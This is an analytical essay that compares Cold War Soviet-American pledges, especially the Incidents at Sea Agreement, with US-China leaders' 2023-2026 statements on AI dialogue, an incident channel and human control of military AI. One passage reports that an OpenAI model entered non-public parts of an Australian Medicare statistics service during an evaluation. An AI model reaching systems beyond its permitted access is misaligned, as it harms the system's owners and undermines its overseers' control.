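A pledge can coordinate what people expect of each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling thought that enemies limit wars in a similar way, and that such limits have to be simple. Two armies can recognize "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. The promise to "always exercise restraint" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify what each side must refrain from doing.

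A pledge can also bind leaders if breaking it would lose them public support. James Fearon, a political scientist, argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home, which gives their rivals some reason to believe the threat. Fearon was writing about crises, but the same logic applies to leaders who publicly sign a promise and then break it. This worked badly in the 1970s because Brezhnev had no voters to fear, and after Angola the American public's anger fell largely on Ford, who had defended détente.

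A signed text gives officials a mandate within their own government, or at least something to cite in an argument. In April 1980 the US Navy counted eight Soviet violations of the Incidents at Sea Agreement against one ship, the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, the head of the Navy considered postponing the annual review with the Soviets, due in Moscow on 12 May. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow. The Basic Principles provided for no such meeting, so nobody could have made that argument about them.

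The same meeting is an example of a pledge opening a channel for talks. Even if both sides sometimes break the rules, regular talks let each learn what the other objects to most.

Many promises are what economists call cheap talk: statements that can be made without giving anything up, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explained in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such statements can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. They suggested asking whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

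A captain's signal of a turn to port usually passes both tests, because a captain who plans to go straight doesn't want the other ship to expect a turn. A promise of restraint fails the second test. A government that plans to arm a client still wants its rival to hold back, so it will sign as readily as a government that intends to keep the promise. The rival therefore learns very little from the signature.

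### A small model

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let g be what a state gains by breaking a pledge, c what it loses if others agree that it broke the pledge, and p the chance that they agree. The others must include someone who can impose that loss, such as the rival government, an ally or a legislature. The state keeps its pledge when p × c exceeds g.

Suppose a state gains 20 units by breaking a pledge but loses 50 if others generally agree that it did. When the clause is vague, the state can usually find a reading that excuses its conduct, so the probability of such agreement might be 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a precise clause.

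| Case | p | c | p × c | g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague clause | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 20 | Breaks it |
| Precise clause | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 20 | Keeps it |
| Vague clause, cost doubled by publicity | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Breaks it |
| Vague clause, cost five times as high | 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 20 | Keeps it |
| Precise clause, much larger gain | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 60 | Breaks it |

The third row shows why publicity does little to make a vague pledge binding. Leaders can raise c by signing at a summit and calling the text historic, but each extra unit of c adds only p units to a violator's expected loss. The state will keep its word only if c exceeds 200 under the vague clause, compared with about 22 under the precise one. Publicity can also lower p, because a government accused in public has more reason to deny the violation.

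The model so far includes no penalty for a state that keeps its pledge. This overstates how well vague clauses bind, since a rival can accuse an innocent government too. Let q be the chance that others condemn a state that has kept its pledge. The condition then becomes (p − q) × c > g. If others would condemn a violator 40 percent of the time and an innocent state 30 percent of the time, breaking the pledge raises the risk of condemnation by only 10 percentage points. With c at 50, the expected penalty rises by only 5 units, the same as in the first row. In the 1970s each superpower could expect complaints about unilateral advantage whatever it did, so neither had much reason to hold back.

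The model also helps distinguish Angola from Afghanistan. Kissinger kept c small over Angola by protecting the strategic arms talks. Over Afghanistan, both p and c were high, but Soviet leaders apparently thought that losing control of a neighboring communist state would be worse. That explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe g directly, and choosing a suitable g afterwards can explain almost any decision. The model is therefore more useful for comparing clauses than for explaining a single case.

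### George's account of the Basic Principles

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought the two governments had agreed on words such as "restraint" and "equality" without agreeing on what they meant. *Managing U.S.–Soviet Rivalry* (1983), which he edited, starts from the hypothesis that both had a strong interest in controlling the costs and risks of their rivalry. Both also wanted a more orderly relationship in the long run, but their ideas about the rules it needed were vague and did not match. In George's account, the Basic Principles recorded the common interest in language that obscured this mismatch.

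This ambiguity was useful at home. Nixon and Kissinger knew that détente would need lasting public support, and leaders on both sides presented the Basic Principles as a sort of charter for détente. A list of their remaining disagreements would not have served that purpose. But hiding a disagreement can be worse than leaving it open. Each government planned around its own reading of the principles, then took the other's conduct for cheating when the other may only have been following a different reading.

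George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, concluded that neither general principles nor the later proposals for a superpower "code of conduct" were workable. He wanted the two governments to work out norms case by case, according to how much each had at stake in each area. For such a norm to hold, they first need a similar view of those stakes. If one side plainly cares much more about a place, the other can accept limits there without losing much. If neither cares a great deal, both may agree to stay out. Agreement is hard when both care deeply, or when each is unsure how much the other cares. A norm also has to be specific enough for both sides to understand it the same way, and they have to discuss it before either has committed forces.

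Angola might have met these conditions early in 1975, when neither superpower had a vital interest there. But Kissinger offered mutual restraint only that December, when Cuban troops were already fighting. Egypt was a harder case, because both superpowers cared about it and neither would concede that the other cared more.

George's approach would raise p one region at a time. It would also give up most of what made the Basic Principles attractive to politicians, because an understanding about arms shipments to one African country is a weak centerpiece for a summit.

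Kühn and Williams (2024) run into the same difficulty in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*. They propose that governments make informal promises about risky military behavior instead of counting weapons, and cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. They admit that their idea leaves open who decides which behavior is responsible.

### The test at sea

If the model is right, the naval agreement should have worked better than the Basic Principles, because it made breaches easier to recognize. Bad behavior at sea was common before the agreement. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers hit the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, suggested in response that the government consider letting the Navy fire when Soviet ships did this.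 The Johnson administration proposed talks instead. A month later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes at an American carrier, killing its whole crew. Even so, Moscow did not accept the proposal until November 1970.

The talks produced rules that a watch officer can apply, which Pedrozo (2012) lists in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must not hinder the maneuvers of the other side's formations, and must keep well clear of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

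The rules are less exact than their reputation, however, because they use the phrase "well clear" instead of a fixed distance. The Soviets wanted fixed distances and raised the idea again at later reviews, but the Americans always refused, partly because such limits would have hampered their intelligence gathering. The phrase was workable because sailors everywhere have a fair idea of what it means, whereas diplomats had no comparable shared sense of "unilateral advantage". Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, lists sailors' common professional culture among the reasons for the agreement's success, along with simplicity, verifiability and lack of publicity.

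The annual reviews were between naval officers, and they started well because of a misunderstood joke. When the first Soviet delegation reached Washington in May 1973 without its luggage, the American admiral, J. P. Weinel, joked to his counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral took him seriously and told others how honest he was, according to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Weinel had told his own team not to gather intelligence and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right.

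Both sides kept these meetings out of the press. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. Gromyko never made a similar admission about Angola. An admission in a closed room does little damage to the side that makes it, so secrecy lowers c, but it seems to have raised p by more. The US Navy also wanted the behavior to stop and did not need to disgrace anyone publicly. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He also said the US Navy had changed the way its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

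That autumn, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships got in the way of the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested, in words the commander of the US Pacific Fleet remembered as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the harassment stopped.

The figures are weaker evidence than these stories. The only before-and-after count comes from Pedrozo, who writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes this from an article by a retired American admiral and does not explain what counted as an incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of David Winkler's history of the agreement, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy as well as the Soviet or Russian one. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviets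 alone would have passed 300 in eight years, so the two figures must use different definitions.

We can be fairly confident that incidents between the two navies declined. Winkler, who knows the American records best, finds a substantial drop over the first decade. Ge, in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, agrees that incidents became both rarer and milder, and as a Chinese army officer he has no obvious reason to favor either navy. But McKinney (2019), in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, and Soviet captains may have listed different American offenses.

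General détente could also explain a drop between 1972 and 1974, but it does not easily explain why the agreement kept working after détente ended. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the October 1973 war, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In the same weeks, the two governments were accusing each other of bad faith under the broad accords.

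### Did the navies simply have less to gain?

A simpler explanation is that g, the gain from breaking a promise, was small at sea. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, who attended the reviews, wrote that neither country wanted its valuable ships damaged by careless officers or an incident that grew into a confrontation between governments. If he was right, the two navies might have kept even a vague promise. Either country stood to gain far more from a foothold in Egypt or Angola than from a near miss with a destroyer.

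This is at least partly right. But harassment must have had some value, because the two navies kept it up for most of the 1960s. Soviet captains used it to show displeasure near their own coasts and to impress nonaligned governments, and both sides used it to collect intelligence. Admiral Zumwalt, who had played this "game of chicken" as a captain, called it dangerous "but exhilarating".

The agreement may have lowered g as well as raised p. Winkler suggests that the Soviet Navy wanted the Americans to treat it as an equal, and that the talks gave it this status without the bumping. The navy was also the only Soviet service with such a relationship, which helped its standing in Moscow. On this view the agreement did change conduct, but part of the effect attributed to clear rules in the model came from prestige.

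The strongest evidence for Hilton's view is what the negotiators left out. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on omitting them. The US Navy presumably thought it had a lot to gain from those encounters. The United States also refused to set fixed distances. The two sides seem to have written clear rules mostly where obeying them meant giving up little.

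The rules also covered only the high seas. In early 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, and Soviet ships rammed both. The lack of a rule there may explain the ramming, but so may the higher stakes, since Moscow was defending its border.

American experience with China is a better test of the two explanations, because the rules are similar and the stakes are higher. A 1998 agreement between the two defense ministries set up annual consultations, and a 2014 memorandum borrowed the 1972 language against simulated attacks. Confrontations continued, so clear rules are evidently not enough when a government wants confrontation. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, one reason they continued is that China wants foreign forces out of waters that the United States considers international. In 2023 the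 admiral nominated to lead American forces in the Pacific said he believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. Pedrozo adds that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

Russia's conduct offers a similar warning. In April 2016 a Russian attack plane passed an estimated 30 feet from an American destroyer in the Baltic, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. The rules were no vaguer than in the 1980s, so either Moscow had more to gain from intimidation by then or it had less to lose in its relations with Washington. The two navies reaffirmed the Incidents at Sea agreement that June and were still meeting in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

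The naval case is therefore good evidence that a pledge can change conduct without an enforcer, and that regular private meetings can keep it working through a very bad period. It is much weaker evidence that better drafting would have saved the Basic Principles. A precise version would have had to say something like "neither side will send tanks to Egypt or Israel without telling the other", which neither government would have signed, even though both would have understood it.

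## What have US and Chinese leaders agreed about AI?

No US president appears to have signed a text on AI with Xi Jinping. The two governments have published readouts (their own summaries of meetings), and officials have added details in speeches and interviews. When both governments publish nearly the same sentence, their officials have almost certainly negotiated it, and neither leader can easily disown it later. A promise that only one government reports is much weaker evidence of an agreement, because the other may only have listened politely.

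| Meeting | Form | On AI, reported by both | On AI or crisis communications, reported by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Separate readouts | The two governments will hold talks on AI | – |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 (officials only) | Separate statements | The talks took place | US: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objections to US restrictions |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Separate readouts with a matching sentence | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
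| Beijing, May 2026 | Reports on the autumn summits trace no AI text to it | – | – |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Separate statements with matching sentences | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China: the two sides will sign a memorandum on military crises |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Chinese readout; American interviews | Nothing in matching words | US: humans must be involved in military decisions. China: Xi's call for human control of AI |

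### From Woodside to Lima

President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. The Chinese readout listed AI talks among the agreed areas for cooperation. Neither readout gave a date or an agenda for the talks. The leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days before the meeting that they would.

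The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

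Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November. According to both readouts, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already adopted similar policies in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement. The two leaders also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that statement is less definite, and about as vague as the 1972 promise of restraint.

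The Lima sentence covers only the final decision. If an AI system identified radar data as incoming missiles and recommended a response, a president who had a few minutes to decide and accepted the recommendation would still have made the decision. The two leaders did not address AI in early warning or targeting, and neither government could inspect the other's command system to see how much its leaders relied on software.

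### Before the Washington summit

Donald Trump has met Xi three times in 2026. The clearest result of their first summit, in Beijing in May, was a Trade Council, which Washington calls the Board of Trade, to choose goods for tariff cuts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, attended that summit and the next one, but reports on the autumn summits date the AI dialogue and the incident channel to September.

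Economic officials handled the preparations for September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said this round of trade consultations had included the two countries' first dialogue on AI under that mechanism. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials had handled the subject. One advantage of moving it to the trade negotiators is that Bessent and He meet often and their leaders listen to them. But it also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, and either side could be tempted to trade one for another.

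Early on 24 September, Trump did not sound as if he was about to announce anything on AI. He wrote that it would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he wrote (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Trump may have misjudged China's position, but more plausibly he meant that neither country wanted binding limits on its own companies.

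### What the two governments announced in September

The US and Chinese governments published separate statements after the summit, and the passages on AI are almost word for word the same, so the two governments clearly did agree on something. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages side by side. Earlier on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, had reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That is still correct in the strict sense, because there was no joint document.

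US and Chinese leaders have agreed to establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
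| Agreed name for the technology | "Super intelligence", according to the White House | None; it uses "AI" throughout |

Trump now calls artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But the Chinese government still wrote "AI" in its statement announcing the results. When reporters asked, its foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice of term and "attaches importance" to it (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, has since changed the American term back to "artificial intelligence" when reporting Bessent's remarks in New York on 10 November about the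 dialogue (Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026)).

Using two terms could be harmless as long as everyone knows that they mean the same thing, but AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human. If a chatbot company's ordinary customer-service software caused trouble, an official who did not want to report it could say that the software was not superintelligent. Beijing's term, "AI", makes that excuse harder to use. The two governments also published different accounts of whether they had agreed on a term, which is a little worrying.

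The difference over dates is smaller still. A meeting in October would have satisfied Washington's text but not Beijing's.

The Chinese readout also said the two governments plan to sign a separate memorandum on how their armed forces can avoid crises and stay in touch during one, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That description does not mention AI, and the one-page Chinese statement contained few details. Beijing cut several contacts between the two militaries in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until the Woodside summit.

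Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That seems to be the intention. Whether the effort succeeds depends on the officials who have to run the dialogue and the channel, and neither government has said much publicly about them.

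### The dialogue since September

Even the number of meetings so far is uncertain. The commerce ministry had counted the September session as the first. But on 8 October, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not say that it had already met. She suggested asking the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

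Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in his 10 November speech. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not include these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so they are an American agenda until Beijing adopts them.

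Comparing testing methods would be useful, but neither side would want to reveal what its best models can do or where its tests fail. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even those.

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, and neither seems to have announced since then that it took place. They may have held it quietly, or they may count the leaders' meeting at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. If they do count that meeting, the exchange was presumably short, because the leaders had much else to discuss.

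On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What the incident channel would do

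The public knows only the purpose of the incident channel so far, so some commentators' comparison of it to the Cold War hot line, or "red telephone", is generous. As Bessent described it, either government could use the channel to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had made a similar point in September, adding that it was unclear what kind of notifications each side would give. Cold War experience suggests that such details decide whether a channel like this works.

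One case shows how hard it is to set the threshold for notifying the other government. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about this incident if the channel had existed.

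One could argue that the US should warn China about the incident, because an American model had got into a foreign government's computers without permission and Chinese officials would want to know whether theirs might be next. One could also argue that the incident was not serious and concerned only OpenAI and Australia. Bessent's phrase "serious incident" does not settle the question. An American official would also have to consider how a warning would look, since it would reveal to a rival that a leading US company had lost control of a model for a while.

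The reverse case is no easier. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If criminals outside China download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, Beijing could reasonably say that it had no incident to report, and it might not even know about the attack until the Americans complained. A channel for reporting one's own accidents would then have to handle complaints too, which Bessent's description does not include.

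The AI channel may also partly overlap with the planned military memorandum. If an AI-guided drone strayed toward the other side's ships, an officer might use the military line, the AI channel or both. Using both in the middle of a crisis could easily send the other side two different messages, because each would go through a separate bureaucracy.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two governments have not settled which incidents call for a warning, or what the side that receives one should do. He warned that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. This risk is the strongest case for having the channel. A runaway model probing a power company's network may look exactly like a hostile government doing so, and a quick message that it is an accident could prevent retaliation. But the receiving side has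 to believe the message, and a government that really was attacking would send the same one.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. As quoted by AsiaOne, he described the agreement in three ways within one interview:

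- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and sends out a thousand drones that choose their own targets, the first version is not satisfied, because the drones are making military decisions by themselves. Whether the second is satisfied depends on whether the "action" is the whole attack or each strike. The third is satisfied, because a human was involved in launching the operation.

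The first version would also go well beyond existing American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve each target. Trump is unlikely to have changed this policy in conversation with Xi, so Bessent probably meant something closer to the third version. Both militaries could accept a rule that a human must launch major operations without changing much. At UN talks in 2018, China defined the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that they would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started.

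"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used in Lima. A tired officer who approves whatever the computer suggests is involved, but it is a stretch to call that control.

The Chinese readout lists no agreement on AI and does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than anything Bessent described, since it also covers civilian AI, but the readout presents it as Xi's own view of what the two countries should do.

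The Chinese readout may omit the promise Bessent described because Xi never made it. Perhaps Xi made a general remark about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent turned this into a commitment about military operations. Or Xi may have made the promise and the readout left it out. Chinese readouts are selective, and this one also omits the Strait of Hormuz, where the two leaders reportedly agreed to restore normal oil shipments. The omission is therefore weak evidence that there was no agreement. But Beijing published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima, so it can confirm a point about military AI when it wants to. For now, the Shenzhen pledge rests on an American official's account. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

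The phrase "minimum guardrails" also comes from the American side. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump used it, or something very like it, in an interview with NBC. He said that he and Xi had talked about "SI", were both very interested in it and thought it would be good to have some minimum safeguards, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not contain the phrase.

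This was still a change for Trump, who two months earlier had wanted to leave things exactly as they were. It is hard to judge how much of a change, because on the same day in Shenzhen he said that he opposed strong regulation to control or suppress AI and would not allow it. The two positions are compatible if he wants a few rules between governments and very few for companies. But almost any rule between governments about dangerous models would eventually require a company to do something, even if only to report an accident.

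After the meeting, Trump also talked about a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, and said he was very confident about the outcome. BigGo Finance's account of these remarks includes no pledge on nuclear risks or AI. Such a pledge would matter a good deal, because Russia and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals and Russia was not a party to the Lima statement.

### Chips, supply chains and rare earths

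Both governments kept restricting each other's technology while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures covered chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

Earlier trade restrictions had also come close to meetings between the two governments. The Biden administration tightened its chip rules in October 2023, a month before Woodside. It announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars on the day of the Geneva talks. Sixteen days after Lima, it restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need and added about 140 Chinese companies and other entities to a trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony,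 which chipmakers and other manufacturers use. China added controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, and the dispute over those supplies was still unresolved at Shenzhen.

The United States has also made an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Just before the November summit, a reporter asked Mao Ning about the agreement and whether it would affect the leaders' meeting. She did not directly say whether it would, but she called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), a China News Service report.

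None of this breaks any promise about AI that the two governments have published, because they never promised to stop competing. Bessent argued on CNBC that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that keeping the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license was still the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own chips.

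AI safety and American export controls are hard to separate in practice. Chinese officials spent part of the Geneva talks objecting to American restrictions, and could do so again in the new dialogue. The United States keeps China from buying the best chips, so when it proposes to discuss how both countries should test the best models, Beijing may suspect that it is less interested in safety than in finding out how far behind China is.

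### "Strategic stability" and the action plan

Beijing treats the AI dialogue as part of a broader vision, which it calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In Shenzhen, Xi called this a new "positioning" that he and Trump had established together. China gives important relationships official labels of this kind, and its officials then judge events by whether they fit the label. In September, Guo called exchanges on AI integral to this vision.

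Arms control experts use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side could gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, so neither feels pressure to do so in a crisis. Beijing's phrase is much broader. Guo defined the relationship as one based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Going by the Shenzhen readout, the phrase covers trade, drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud and AI. Xi also asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. A Chinese official could therefore treat an arms sale to Taiwan as a failure of strategic stability, which would confuse an American arms control expert.

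The American version only partly overlaps with the Chinese one. In his November speech, Bessent said he wanted a "constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", and the White House fact sheet has "fair and reciprocal" in its title. Both governments use "constructive" and "reciprocal". Bessent uses "balance" largely to refer to the trade deficit. "Respect" is Beijing's word, and it usually includes respect for China's claims over Taiwan.

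The older phrase "peaceful coexistence" has also come back. China's commerce ministry said that the September trade talks, including the session on AI, had followed the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation". Beijing's use of the phrase goes back to five principles that it agreed with India in 1954, including non-aggression and non-interference. It does not include the Soviet idea of a continuing class struggle, so what Brezhnev meant by the phrase is not a reason for Americans to distrust it when China uses it.

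The only new agreement listed in the Shenzhen readout is to "map out" an action plan for building this relationship. The readout gives no deadline for the plan and does not say whether it will cover AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires in January, and Trump has asked Xi to do more for American farmers.

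## Which lessons carry over to leaders' statements on AI?

The Soviet–American record suggests five lessons for the AI statements. The warning about undefined terms carries over best, and the one about third parties needs the most changes. On several points, the history of crisis hotlines between Washington and Beijing since 1998 is a better guide than the events of 1973.

### Undefined terms invite rival readings

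Both governments now say that humans should control AI, much as Nixon and Brezhnev both promised restraint. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Otherwise they could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. One army might have an officer approve every target while another has an officer approve a week of strikes in advance, and both could claim that a human was in control.

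Definitions go out of date, which is a reason not to insist on them. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned that measures built around current AI capabilities would stay relevant for a few months at most. Loose terms can also work, as "well clear" did at sea.

But "well clear" worked partly because neither navy gained much by interpreting it loosely. An army that has spent heavily on autonomous weapons gains a lot by interpreting "human control" loosely, so the trouble with the 1972 Basic Principles is likely to recur there. Vagueness does less harm to the incident channel, because an official who is unsure whether an event counts can report it anyway, even if doing so is somewhat embarrassing.

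A definition of an AI incident would still help. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes counting only discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property and which call for an urgent, large-scale response. Under that definition, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about the OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare statistics service.

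### A duty to consult needs a trigger, an addressee and a deadline

Article IV had a vague trigger, named no channel and set no deadline beyond the word "immediately". The existing lines between Washington and Beijing have similar gaps. Karson and Koh report that the telephone link between the two defense ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. A malfunctioning AI agent could do all its damage before the call took place.

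The lack of a clear contact for AI is mainly a problem on the American side. Baptista and Chen point out that China's foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, while the US government spreads the subject across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading laboratories. They would similarly pair China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator.

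But a strict deadline could backfire. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says that Chinese officials below the top level risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. They don't want to reply until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If the rules required an answer within an hour, Beijing would probably miss the first deadline, and Washington could then complain about the breach as well as the original incident.

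Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. Such a line would avoid some of these problems. A short deadline for acknowledgment seems realistic, even if a deadline for a reply does not.

In 1973, each government could be expected to know what its own missiles were doing, but a government may learn of an AI incident only when a company reports it. The trigger for a duty to notify would therefore also have to change, so that the duty starts when the government learns of the incident.

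### Third parties can defeat a pledge between two capitals

Sadat started the 1973 war against Soviet advice, and Moscow said it could not speak for Cuba in Angola. Other governments could upset a US–China understanding on AI in the same way. If an autonomous Taiwanese or Philippine drone fired on a Chinese ship, a promise between Trump and Xi would not cover it. Companies and criminals can also upset such an understanding, especially once anyone can download a capable model.

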